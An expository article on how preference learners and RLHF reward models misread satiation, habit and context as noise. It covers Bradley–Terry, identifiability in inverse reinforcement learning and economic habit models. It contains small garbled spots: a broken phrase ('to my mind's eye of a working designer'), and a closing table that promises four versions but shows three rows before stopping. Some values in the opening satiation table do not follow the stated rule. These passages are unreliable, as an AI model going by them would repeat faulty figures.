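# When Inconsistent Choices Are Not Noise: Satiation, Habit and Context in Learning Human Preferences

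## How systems learn preferences from choices

A preference learner is any system that estimates what people want from their choices, ratings or comparisons. One example is the recommender behind a music or video service. Another is a reward model, which learns from human judgements to score outputs. Developers then use those scores to train another model, usually a chatbot. Most preference learners are built on the assumption that people have fixed preferences and report them with some random error. This assumption causes problems when what people want depends on what they have just had.

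For example, a listener might have two songs to choose from. Song A gives 3 units of enjoyment when fresh. Each play adds 1 to a satiation level, which halves with every new period, and each unit of satiation reduces the enjoyment by 3. Song B always gives 1.8. The listener always picks whichever song is more enjoyable at the moment.

| Period | Satiation with A | Enjoyment from A | Enjoyment from B | Choice |
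|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3.00 | 1.80 | A |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.80 | B |
| 3 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 1.80 | A |
| 4 | 0.63 | 1.13 | 1.80 | B |
| 5 | 0.31 | 2.06 | 1.80 | A |
| 6 | 0.66 | 1.03 | 1.80 | B |

In the long run, A is worth about 2 each time the listener is due to play it and about 1 in the period right after, while B's value is between the two. So the listener alternates between A and B indefinitely.

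A model that gives each song one fixed score would score A and B equally, because the record holds equal numbers of each, and would treat the alternation as noise. Yet anyone who knew which song was played last could predict every choice. In *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, Leqi, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020) plot an item with these same numbers as one case of a more general satiation model. They say that proposed recommendation algorithms seldom include such dynamics and treat preferences as fixed.

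### Comparisons and reward models

The standard rule for turning comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. Zermelo introduced it in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952, according to Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. The probability of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between two fixed scores, a and b:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

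A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Solving the formula for the gap shows that a − b equals the logarithm of the odds, log(P / (1 − P)). For a 50:50 record the odds are 1 and their logarithm is 0, so the scores that fit best are equal.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used this rule to train agents on video games and simulated robotics. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one, declared a tie or passed. The reward model predicted a reward for each moment of a clip, and the sum was the clip's score in the formula. Training adjusted the model to make the contractors' choices more probable, while the agent learned to earn the predicted reward. A tie entered the data as half a vote for each clip. Two ties therefore produce the same training signal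 as one choice in each direction, so this method cannot distinguish a person who does not care from one who wants each option in turn.

Reward models for chatbots are trained in much the same way. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers usually take a language model, add a small layer that outputs a single numerical score for a prompt and a response, and train the model on pairs of responses in which an annotator chose one over the other. The loss for each pair is −log P, where P is the probability that the formula gives to the annotator's choice. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on score differences and warns against reading the raw score as an absolute measure of value. Adding 10 to every score would leave the probabilities and the loss unchanged.

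Much of the information about a choice never reaches the model. Annotators may compare two responses on a five-point or eight-point scale, from one being much better to the other being much better, but developers commonly reduce the answer to a win or loss. In the basic setup, the model receives the prompt and the responses, but not who answered, at what time of day, or after how many earlier comparisons. Any such hidden context that affects the answers can distort the fitted scores. The textbook lists as an open question how repetitive labelling shifts an annotator's preferences.

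### Ratings, clicks and plays

A long-standing design for recommender systems gives every user and every item a short list of numbers. To predict how much a user likes an item, the system multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. When the data are star ratings, training adjusts the numbers until the predictions are close to the ratings.

Plays and clicks come without ratings, so the designer needs a rule for interpreting them. *Collaborative Item Embedding Model for Implicit Feedback Data* (2018) describes one, weighted matrix factorisation. A single interaction counts as liking (p = 1) and none counts as not liking (p = 0). Repeats raise only the confidence, c = 1 + αr, where r is the number of interactions and α is a positive constant. Training then minimises the sum of c × (p − prediction)² over all users and items, plus a penalty that keeps the model's parameters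 small. If a user plays song A fifty times and song B fifty times, both count as liked with equal confidence. The calculation uses neither the order of the plays nor the reasons for the behaviour, even though a purchase may be a gift and a viewer may be asleep in front of the television.

Newer recommenders do use the order of choices. Xu, Hsiao and Bhattacharya (2026), in *Towards Generalizable and Efficient Large-Scale Generative Recommenders*, describe a Netflix model that learns to predict later events in a viewing history from earlier ones, much as a language model predicts words. Each training cycle covers 2 trillion behaviour tokens, and Netflix repeats the cycle frequently, partly because preferences change. Such a model could learn an alternating pattern like A, B, A, B from the history alone.

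The Netflix team also tested how well the model's predictions held up as they aged. They scored the model on how near the top of its list it placed the titles people went on to watch. For short-horizon engagement, the score fell by 31% when the predictions were a day old and by 41% when they were two days old. For long-horizon taste, it fell by at most 4%. Some of the short-horizon drop occurs because the viewer may already have watched the top suggestion. Still, the difference is roughly what one would expect if people had lasting tastes as well as wants that change from day to day.

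Predicting the next play is different from estimating how much the listener valued it. A sequence model could reproduce the two-song record perfectly without representing the fall in A's enjoyment from 3 to 2. The same distinction applies to social media. X ranks posts by the predicted probability that a user will engage with them, which its model learns from past likes, replies and shares, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reported.

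### What the formula assumes

Many versions of the Bradley–Terry formula carry one more number, β, which researchers call the rationality parameter. (Its inverse is the temperature.) It multiplies the score gap:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(a − b)))

When β = 0, the person chooses at random, regardless of the scores. As β grows, the person picks the higher-scoring option more reliably. If two options' scores differ by 1, the person picks the higher-scoring one 52% of the time when β is 0.1 and 99% of the time when β is 5. Comparisons alone cannot determine β, because doubling it and halving every score leaves every probability unchanged. Researchers often set it to 1.

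Under this formula, the two-song record implies that either the songs tie or β is zero and the listener picks at random. Both are wrong, because the listener is never indifferent and chooses the better song every time, as if β were infinite.

The model's fixed scores rule out the correct reading. Fang and colleagues describe the utilities in the basic model as static, though their survey also covers extensions in which scores vary with time or with recorded circumstances. A second assumption is that answers are independent. In *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025) state that their own method treats each piece of feedback as independent of the rest, given the reward function. The formula also makes the error rate depend only on the score gap. It therefore predicts the same split among annotators for two dull essays one point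 apart as for two brilliant essays one point apart, at any time of day.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar list, adds that preferences must be transitive and fit on a single scale, and acknowledges that real data often violate these assumptions. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) go further and argue that static, context-free preferences are the wrong target for a general assistant.

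The two-song listener badly breaks the assumptions. A's value swings between high and low, each choice determines the next, and there are no errors for the score gap to explain. The model still fits the choice frequencies. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that Bradley–Terry training finds the scores whose predicted choice frequencies are closest to the observed ones. With two songs, the only frequency to match is one half, and equal scores match it exactly. More plays would leave the estimate unchanged and make the designer more confident in it.

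### The case for treating variation as noise

Designers know that people are more complicated than this, and they have good reasons for using the formula anyway.

Preference data are scarce, so it helps to have few unknowns to estimate. A full table of choice probabilities for n items has n(n − 1)/2 free entries, while Bradley–Terry needs only n − 1 numbers. For 1,000 songs, the table has 499,500 unknowns and Bradley–Terry has 999. If each listener has a separate state at each moment, the unknowns soon outnumber the answers. Human comparisons are also expensive. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a contract of about $500,000 as small. Christiano and colleagues designed their method to need little human feedback, and used it on less than 1% of the agent's interactions.

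Estimation is simple too. Logistic regression is among the best-understood tools in statistics, and if the choice probabilities follow the formula, training recovers them given enough data. The obvious way to allow for hidden states is to mix several Bradley–Terry models, one for each state, but Fang and colleagues call such mixtures "notoriously difficult to analyze". They also cite a result that, among all models with the same average scores, Bradley–Terry leaves the outcomes of comparisons as uncertain as possible. A designer who knows nothing about people's states can reasonably want a model that makes so few assumptions.

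The best argument, to my mind's eye of a working designer, would be averaging.

 

An annotator in a bad mood may rate everything lower, but this doesn't affect a comparison, because both responses lose the same amount. Other moods favour one response over the other. If they favour each response equally often, the better one still gets more votes across many annotators, though by a narrower margin. Collecting more answers reduces the remaining random error. On a close pair, the observed share of votes is typically off by about 5 percentage points with 100 independent answers and by half a point with 10,000. A chatbot's developers usually cannot know what mood its users will be in, so an average over moods may be exactly what they need.

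Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues also found experimental support for this in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, where they simulated people giving feedback on routes through small grid worlds. Some of the simulated people had systematic biases, such as short-sightedness, that the learner knew nothing about. Fitting β from 20 calibration answers gave better reward estimates than leaving it at 1, even though these biases were not random error, and a study with real users gave similar results. Setting β too high made the estimates far worse than setting it too low, because each choice against the true reward makes that reward look exponentially less likely as β rises. A designer in doubt should therefore choose a lower β, which assumes more noise. However, the calibration relied on people pursuing a reward that the researchers already knew, and nobody has such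 a known reward for a listener's taste in songs. Beating a default β is also easier than beating a model that includes the bias.

### Two opposite mistakes

A state is a temporary or slowly changing condition of the person that alters what they want, such as satiation, habit or mood. Context is the circumstances of a choice, such as the time, who else is present or the other options shown. Noise is variation in choices that no information about the person, their history or the occasion would help to predict.

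By that definition, the two-song listener's choices contain no noise, and treating the alternation as noise leaves the listener worse off. Suppose the service acts on the equal scores and shuffles the two songs at random. Satiation then averages one half, so song A is worth 1.5 on average and the listener gets 1.65 per period. Song B on repeat would have given 1.8, and the listener's own alternation gives about 1.9. If the service instead broke the tie in favour of A and played only that song, the listener's enjoyment would fall toward zero.

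The opposite mistake is to infer a state when none influenced the choices. If a listener chooses by flipping a coin, six choices will alternate perfectly one time in 32, so among a million such listeners about 31,000 will look exactly like the satiated one. A service that looked for satiation would find it in all of them and start holding back songs for no reason. Longer records help, since twenty flips alternate perfectly only about once in 524,000 tries, but many people make only a handful of recorded choices between any one pair.

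Annotation carries the same risk. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), annotators' answers range from stable preferences, to weak ones that depend on how the question comes up, to responses with no preference behind them. The field has no tools yet, the paper adds, for telling where a given answer falls in that range. Suppose an annotator who has no preference between two chatbot responses reverses a judgement after lunch. If the developer attributes the reversal to tiredness, the reward model will include a tiredness effect that does not exist, and the chatbot will learn to cater to it.

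## Random error, temporary states and other causes of changing answers

An annotator who reverses a judgement after lunch may be tired, may have learned something, or may never have had a view. If someone choosing between soup and salad orders soup on Monday and salad on Tuesday, there are at least eight possible explanations, and which one is right affects what we should expect them to order on Wednesday.

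| Cause | What differed on Tuesday | Forecast for Wednesday |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | Nothing that anyone could have used to predict it | The usual odds, whatever happened on Tuesday |
| Temporary state | The person's condition, such as being tired of soup | Soup again, once the state has passed |
| Changed context | The circumstances, such as hot weather | Soup if it is cold, salad if it is hot |
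| Preference drift | The person's lasting taste | Salad, and salad next month too |
| New information | What the person believes about the food | Salad, until the belief changes |
| Time inconsistency | How soon the person would eat | One answer when ordering ahead, another at the counter |
| Constructed preference | What the question brought to mind | Whatever the next wording brings to mind |
| Non-attitude | Nothing relevant, since the person has no preference | A coin flip, or a habit such as taking the first item listed |

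Attributing changed answers to random error means assuming that the person has a stable preference but sometimes fails to act on it. Under this assumption, someone who chooses soup 73% of the time has a 73% chance of ordering it on Wednesday, whatever they ordered on Tuesday, and there is a 39% chance that their orders on any two days will differ.

A single changed choice could reflect a temporary state or preference drift, and only later choices can show which. New information can look like drift too, but what the person wants stays the same. A diner who stops ordering a soup after reading that it is very salty may have wanted low-salt food all along, and will probably order the soup again if the label turns out to be wrong. Beliefs also affect the judgements that train reward models. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a human study in which priming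 people with different beliefs about an agent's abilities changed which of its behaviours they preferred. A rater who expects a robot to act perfectly may favour a route that is disastrous for a robot that makes mistakes.

Time inconsistency means that a person's ranking of two outcomes changes as the outcomes get closer. The usual model is hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward t steps away by 1 + kt, where k sets the person's impatience. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of a gym. Membership costs 1 now, exercise costs 16 one step later, and the benefit is 30 one step after that. With k = 1, the plan to join and exercise is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, but once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1. A "naive" person joins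 and never exercises. A "sophisticated" one foresees this and doesn't join, while a "resolute" one joins and sticks to the plan. Exponential discounting, which shrinks value by the same fraction at every step, is the only kind that never produces such reversals.

The last two causes involve people with no settled preference to report. In the first, irrelevant details influence the answer. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and another in which the order of questions changed how people assessed their own values. Ordinary context effects are different, because someone who wants soup in cold weather has a preference that depends on the weather and could tell you so, while nobody wants their social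 security number to affect what they would pay for chocolate. The second cause is the non-attitude, long known to survey researchers, in which the person doesn't form even a passing preference. Listing the options in the opposite order may then be enough to reverse how the person ranks them.

### Four hard cases

A person who eats pizza at lunch and refuses it at dinner may be satiated, may never eat pizza in the evening, or may have been made ill by the lunch. Satiation is the obvious explanation, and it predicts that pizza will appeal again in a day or two. Offering pizza at dinner after a lunch without it would help separate the first two explanations, because someone who had been satiated would now accept it, while someone who thinks of it as lunch food would refuse again. If the person refuses pizza at every meal for a month, the bad lunch or a lasting change of taste becomes more likely.

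A dieter who resolves every morning to skip dessert but eats cake every night is a harder case to interpret. The dieter may give in because the cake is available immediately, or because they are tired and hungry by evening. Offering them a slice at nine in the morning, to eat at once, could help separate these explanations. They should accept if immediacy is the cause and refuse if evening tiredness and hunger are. A third possibility is that the dieter likes cake more than being thin and doesn't mean the morning resolutions. Refusing to keep cake in the house is evidence against this, since it makes sense only for someone who expects to be tempted and would rather not be.

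Suppose someone picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. Fixed scores can't produce this cycle without error, but with error it is common. Someone who chooses by coin flip produces a cycle a quarter of the time, and someone whose scores for A, B and C are one point apart does so about one time in eight. So a single cycle is weak evidence of anything. But Bradley–Terry makes the two directions equally likely, so it doesn't account for someone who keeps cycling the same way.

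Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, states that fixed scores can reproduce a set of choice probabilities only if the log odds add up to zero around every cycle. Votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of two chatbots, broke this condition by more than sampling noise would explain. But those votes come from many people, and a group's preferences can form a cycle even when no member's preferences do. If three voters rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. The Arena result is therefore good evidence against a single score for each chatbot, but poor evidence that any one voter is inconsistent.

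Finally, a rater might score the same chatbot greeting 7, then 5, then 8 out of 10. The rater may have an opinion of about 7 and report it with error, or may have no opinion. Averaging many scores won't distinguish the two, because the average also settles on a number when the rater has no opinion, though that number reflects how the rater uses the scale. A rater who nearly always scores a rude greeting lower than this one has a view about rudeness, but may still have a non-attitude about which of two polite greetings is better.

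### "Pizza after pizza"

There is a quick way to make the pizza case consistent. The person accepted pizza at lunch and refused "pizza after pizza" at dinner. Those are different outcomes, so the two choices never conflicted. The same move works on any record:

1. Two choices conflict only if the person ranked the same options differently.
2. Whether two options count as the same depends on how the analyst describes them.
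3. Any two occasions differ in some respect, if only in the date.
4. The analyst may write that difference into the description of the options.
5. So under a fine enough description no option appears twice, and no record contains a conflict.

This also works for someone who chooses by flipping a coin. Described this way, 100 choices between pairs involve 200 different options, each seen once. Scoring every chosen option 1 and every rejected option 0 fits the choices perfectly, but the scores can't predict the next choice, because its two options have no scores yet. If every possible record of choices is consistent, we learn nothing about a person by calling them consistent. Filipović, in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, credits this objection to the philosopher John Broome.

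Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that the standard idea of consistency was confused. In one example, a dinner guest takes no fruit when a single apple is left in the bowl, but takes an apple when there are two. This violates the usual axioms, because adding a second apple shouldn't make the first one better than nothing. But the choices make sense if the guest is being polite. Sen argued that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

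In *Weighing Goods* (1991), Broome answers by restricting the fourth premise so that two outcomes count as different only if the difference could justify preferring one to the other. His character Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, and rather go mountaineering than stay at home. Maurice can escape the cycle by treating staying at home as two outcomes, depending on which trip he turned down. Broome allows this only if it is reasonable to care about the difference. For example, staying at home might be cowardly when the alternative was mountaineering.

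*Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2018) disputes the need for such a rule. It defends the view that any coherent set of preferences is acceptable, because decision theory already assumes that a problem's representation captures what is relevant. *Rational choice* proposes a different constraint, that a series of choices should never lead a person to an outcome they would have rejected if offered everything at once. Suppose someone with the cycle above would choose only A if offered all three options together. Offered A or C, they choose C. Then, offered C or B, they choose B, which they would have rejected from the full set. But applying this test also requires deciding whether B at the end of the series is the same option as B in the full set. According to Hudík, in *When x Becomes x'*, choice theorists have no systematic rule for this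 and rely on intuition and modelling skill.

A preference learner can use a more modest rule and keep a distinction if it recurs and improves forecasts. "Pizza after pizza" qualifies because there will be other days with pizza at lunch, whereas "pizza on 4 March" applies to only one day. This rule can conflict with Broome's. If a rater tends to pick whichever response is on the left, knowing the position helps predict the choice, but position gives no reason to prefer an answer. So a distinction can be useful in a model of how people choose even if it should be left out of a model of what they want.

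### Why behaviour alone is not enough

The dieter who eats cake may be doing what they want or lapsing from it. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that an observer can't tell which from behaviour alone. They divide a person into two parts. A reward function R scores every action in every situation. A planner p turns those scores into a policy π, a complete rule for what the person does, so that π = p(R). The planner contains all the person's biases and errors. An observer sees only π and tries to work out both p and R.

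For any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. One such planner produces π whatever the reward is. This holds even if the observer knows the policy perfectly, so watching the person for longer wouldn't help identify their reward function.

Preferring simple explanations does not rule out silly ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together, and some silly explanations are very short by this measure. The dieter might want nothing and follow a routine. They might want exactly what they do at each moment, resolutions in the morning and cake at night. Or they might want the opposite of everything they do and fail every time. A program for any of these needs only a description of the policy plus a few instructions. Every explanation must contain enough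 information to produce the policy, so none can be much shorter than these.

The sensible explanation, that the dieter wants to lose weight but gives in to cake when it is close, must specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes it longer than the silly explanations, but they present this as a conjecture. This is the weaker half of their case, because the sensible explanation could be long and still be the shortest way to produce such complicated behaviour. A similar argument would suggest that simplicity can't help physicists find the laws of nature, since "the laws make everything happen exactly as it did" is a short addition to a list of events.

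A second result doesn't depend on the conjecture. If we reverse the sign of every score in the sensible explanation and have the planner reverse it back, the behaviour stays the same and the description grows by only a few symbols, but the dieter now wants to gain weight and systematically acts against that wish. So even if the sensible explanation is among the shortest, its exact opposite is too. Whatever an assistant does, it loses at least half of the most it could lose under some candidate reward function.

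The solution is to add what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people plausibly want or what counts as a mistake. People make such assumptions all the time. When a friend eats the cake and says "I wish I hadn't", most of us take the remark as evidence about what the friend wants. Observers often agree on these judgements, so they must share assumptions they didn't learn from behaviour alone.

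Economists face a similar problem when they try to infer preferences, beliefs and patience together. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that choice probabilities reveal only differences in the total value of the options, and that many combinations of preferences, beliefs and patience produce the same differences. For example, someone who skips the gym may dislike exercise, care little about next year, or doubt that exercise works.

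Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove that the problem remains even for one simple bias. Their simulated user tries several options and learns which succeed most often. Suppose an option works 50% of the time, but the user mistakes 40% of its failures for successes, so it seems to work 70% of the time. An unbiased user with an option that really works 70% of the time will behave in exactly the same way, so an observer who sees only actions can only guess which user is biased. Confirmation bias is easier to detect if the observer can intervene by forcing a long run of failures, because an unbiased user then abandons the option while a confident, biased user keeps choosing it. It is not yet known whether an observer could detect confirmation bias by watching alone.

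### Modelling temptation and false beliefs

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, had already built such assumptions into a learner. They modelled an agent that walks through a small grid town to find a meal. The agent's choices are noisy, but it usually takes the action with the highest expected value. It may discount hyperbolically, in the naive or the sophisticated way, and may be wrong about which restaurants are open. The learner starts with a probability for each combination of preferences, beliefs, impatience and noise, then uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the combinations that make the observed walk more likely.

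In one walk, the agent takes the shortest path towards a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop and goes in. It had ignored a closer branch of the same shop, so a preference for donuts alone doesn't explain the route. If the agent knows the town and the two branches are equally good, the learner concludes that either the noise is very high or the agent is naive and prefers the café, but not by enough to resist the donuts nearby. In another walk, the agent reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the temptation, which suggests that it is sophisticated. But if a noodle shop on the longer route is closed, the agent may have gone there first because it believed the shop was open.

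In the most striking case, the agent takes three walks, two ending at a donut shop and one at the café. A learner that allows only for noise infers that the agent prefers donuts, but one that also allows for time inconsistency gives a 59% probability that the agent prefers the café. A lower prior probability of high noise raises that figure, so how much the learner attributes to temptation depends on its prior assumptions about noise.

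Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with those of human subjects. In the first experiment, 120 people saw the agent go to the café on earlier occasions, then rated explanations of the first two walks. They gave the highest ratings to yielding to temptation and to avoiding it. In the second, without the earlier evidence, 31 people explained one walk in their own words and 40 explained the other. Their three most common kinds of explanation matched the model's top three, and both the people and the model now ranked false beliefs and simple preferences above time inconsistency. In the third, 50 people saw the three walks, and 54% thought that the agent preferred the café, close to the model's 59%.

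The 54% has a margin of error of 7 points, so it is consistent with an even split. The comparison also tests whether the model reasons about a stranger as people do, and people could be wrong about strangers. Nobody could check the answers, because the walker was a figure on a grid with no preferences of its own. The experiments do undermine the rule that people value most what they choose most, since many subjects rejected it.

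### When the model of the person is wrong

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour. A model is misspecified when the real process is not among those it allows. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of misspecification. In statistical misspecification, the model is too limited to represent the behaviour or the values it has to estimate. In behavioural misspecification, the person doesn't make decisions in the way the model assumes. In that case the method can still return a definite reward function, but that function may not be the person's own.

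A model can predict choices accurately and still be wrong about what a person wants. Suppose a cellist practises scales for 99 mornings and gives a concert on the hundredth. A model in which she loves scales is right 99% of the time, but it also predicts that she would keep practising them if the concert were cancelled, when she may only be preparing for the concert. Or suppose someone puts off a report until the day it is due. A perfectly patient person who cared about the report would have written it straight away, so a model that doesn't allow for procrastination assigns a higher probability each day to the writer not caring. When the writer finishes the report on the last day, the model can only treat the whole delay as noise.

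*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier theory on how bad errors in inferred rewards can get. An incorrect model of behaviour almost always leads to an incorrect reward function. The standard noise model, with its parameter β, is guaranteed to identify the best policy only for people who take the best action most often, which excludes someone who prefers the café but eats donuts two times out of three. In settings with continuous actions, tiny errors in the behaviour model can cause almost unlimited errors in the inferred reward.

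These are worst cases. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, say that no realistic model will ever be free of misspecification, except perhaps in very narrow domains, but they also cite experiments in which less misspecification meant smaller errors. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that if the learner is wrong only about the noise level, which amounts to rescaling every reward, the loss grows with the square of the mismatch, so halving the mismatch cuts the loss to about a quarter. The result assumes that some reward function close to the true one explains the person's behaviour, which may be true of a noisy but sensible person but may not be true of the dieter.

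Even knowing the right bias is not always enough. Skalse and Abate assume that the learner knows exactly how the person discounts the future and has unlimited data. Several reward functions still fit the behaviour, and they can imply different best choices for the same person under exponential discounting. The problem arises in nearly every environment where an episode must end within a fixed number of steps. An assistant could therefore predict the gym member perfectly and still not know what a more patient version of that person would choose.

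Pairwise comparisons have a similar problem. In Xing's model, the log odds of a choice equal a default tendency plus the difference in value multiplied by the attention the rater pays to it. A 50:50 record may mean that two responses are equally good, or that one has a serious flaw that raters rarely notice. Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C, but only B's advantage over C is easy to see. A beats each of the others 52% of the time, and B beats C 62% of the time. The majority is correct for every pair. But when each pair appears equally often, Bradley–Terry ranks options by total wins, so B comes first, with 110 wins in 200 comparisons against 104 for A. More votes wouldn't fix this, and Xing proves that comparison data alone can't generally separate value, attention and default tendencies.

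An unrecorded state can distort a learned reward in a similar way. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that when a model omits relevant states, the reward it learns can absorb people's beliefs and constraints. If commuters avoid a bridge because it is closed, a model without data on the closure may learn that they dislike the bridge. Likewise, a model with no record of the diner's lunch may learn that the diner dislikes pizza.

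Some recent work tries to reduce the damage without a full model of the person. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes varying β across comparisons, so that answers likely to reflect a bias count for less. This requires knowing where to expect bias, and it would also discount a real preference that looked like a bias. Schwarzer and colleagues train a system on examples of behaviour paired with the true rewards, so that it learns to infer rewards directly, without an assumed model of behaviour. It came close to the best possible score on an earlier benchmark of suboptimal behaviour, and in simulated robot tasks it inferred goals from even very poor demonstrations as well as those demonstrations allowed. But new behaviour must resemble the training examples, and someone must supply the true rewards. A designer can do this for a robot arm reaching for a target,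 but for the dieter, someone would first have to decide whether eating the cake was a mistake.

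## How satiation and habit change what people want

Economists were arguing about the diner who refuses a second pizza long before anyone trained a reward model. Their standard account of choices over time is the discounted utility model, which Paul Samuelson proposed in 1937. The person adds up the enjoyment from each period, giving later periods less weight:

U = v(x₁) + δv(x₂) + δ²v(x₃) + …

Here x is the amount consumed in a period, v converts it into enjoyment, and δ is a number slightly below 1. Each period's enjoyment depends only on what the person consumes in that period. Economists call this consumption independence. It implies that someone choosing between an Italian and a Thai restaurant tonight doesn't care which one they went to last night.

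The economists who built the model had doubts about this assumption. Samuelson wrote in 1952 that the wine he drank yesterday and the wine he would drink tomorrow should affect how he traded wine against milk today. Tjalling Koopmans, who derived the model from axioms in 1960, admitted that the assumption was not very realistic. But the model was simple, and it became the standard. A Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option a fixed score, makes much the same assumption.

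### How economists modelled habit

Robert Pollak proposed one of the first formal alternatives in 1970. In his model, people need a certain amount of each good before they start to enjoy it, and part of that amount depends on what they consumed in the last period. Suppose a coffee drinker needs one cup plus half of yesterday's total. After a two-cup day they need two cups and would enjoy a third, but after a four-cup day they need three cups just to reach the minimum.

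Pollak later asked, in *Habit formation and long-run utility functions*, whether a fixed utility function could at least describe the choices people settle into once their habits stop changing. For the linear habits he studied, it could, but only under certain conditions. So fixed preferences may not explain a person's behaviour even after it settles down.

In 1973, Harl Ryder and Geoffrey Heal replaced last period's consumption with a weighted average of all past consumption, in which recent periods count most, so that habits could build up and fade gradually. They also studied how consumption at one time affects the appeal of consumption at others. In the standard example, a guest invited to a big dinner eats a larger breakfast and a lighter lunch. The expected dinner seems to make eating more appealing at breakfast but less appealing at lunch.

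Biswas, in *A Note on Complementarity Over Time*, objected to how Ryder and Heal defined "going together". Their test is whether a bigger dinner makes breakfast more valuable relative to some third meal. Biswas showed that breakfast and dinner could pass this test when the third meal was lunch but fail it when it was high tea. He suggested asking only whether more of one meal increases the extra enjoyment from the other. His objection is to the definition and does not dispute that the guest eats less at lunch.

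Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, applied this approach to addiction and assumed that the person plans ahead. Past consumption builds up a stock, which decays at a constant rate and affects how much the person wants the next unit. For a harmful good such as cigarettes, a larger stock makes the next cigarette more desirable, but it also increases the future harm from smoking it, which a far-sighted smoker takes into account. Becker and Murphy call someone potentially addicted if the increase in desire outweighs the increase in harm, so that smoking more today leads to smoking more later. This is more likely if the person cares little about the future or if the effects of past smoking wear off quickly.

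In Becker and Murphy's model, two people with identical tastes can end up as a heavy smoker and a non-smoker. If consumption starts above a threshold it keeps growing, and if it starts below the threshold it falls to zero. They think this explains why few people smoke just a little. Preferences in this account are the same fixed function throughout, and only the stock of past consumption changes.

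Researchers can test whether smokers plan ahead by checking whether they respond to a price rise before it happens. Becker, Grossman and Murphy (1990), in *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction*, estimated that a 10% price rise lasting one period cuts smoking by 3% in that period, by 1.5% in the next, and by about 0.7% in the period before. A permanent 10% rise cuts it by 4% in the short run and 7.5% in the long run. We would expect a habit to adjust gradually. The drop before the price rise is a more distinctive prediction of planning ahead, but it is also the smallest of these effects.

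### Satiation and habit in one model

None of these models focuses on the diner who has simply had enough pizza. Baucells and Sarin (2007), in *Predicting Utility Under Satiation and Habituation*, combine satiation with habit. (By "habituation" they mean habit formation, whereas psychologists usually use the word for a weakening response to repetition.) A person begins each period with a habit level r, the amount they are used to, and a satiation level y, left over from recent consumption. Consuming an amount x gives them

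enjoyment = v(y + x − r) − v(y)

and the two levels then change:

new r = αx + (1 − α)r

new y = γ(y + x − r)

The parameter α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the person gets used to things. If it is 0, the habit level never changes, and if it is 1, the person is used to whatever they consumed last period. The parameter γ, also between 0 and 1, is the share of satiation that lasts into the next period. Only consumption above the habit level adds to satiation, so someone used to classical music can listen to it all day without tiring. If α and γ are both 0 and the person starts with no habit or satiation, the model reduces to discounted utility.

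In their numerical examples, v is the square root of positive amounts, so each additional unit adds less than the last. For negative amounts, v is −2.25 times the square root of the shortfall, because people tend to mind losses more than they value gains of the same size.

The formula subtracts v(y) because the person starts partway up the curve, and only the further rise counts as new enjoyment. In the standard model with a square-root curve, two slices of cake are worth 1.41 if eaten together but, oddly, 2 if eaten a few seconds apart. In the combined model, this difference disappears as the gap between slices shrinks to zero. A later paper, *On the Axiomatization of the Satiation and Habit Formation Utility Models* (He, Dyer and Butler, 2013), gives conditions on a person's preferences that imply a general version of the model.

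Suppose someone starts with no habit or satiation, consumes one unit, gets enjoyment v(1) = 1 from it, and is then offered another. If α and γ are both 0.5, their habit and satiation levels are each 0.5 when they get the offer. The table compares four versions of this person. The last column shows the difference between having the second unit and going without it, which is also what they would be willing to pay for it.

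| What carries over | Enjoyment from a second unit | Enjoyment from going without | Willingness to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Habit alone | 0.71 | −1.59 | 2.30 |
| Satiation alone | 0.52 | 0 | 0.52 |
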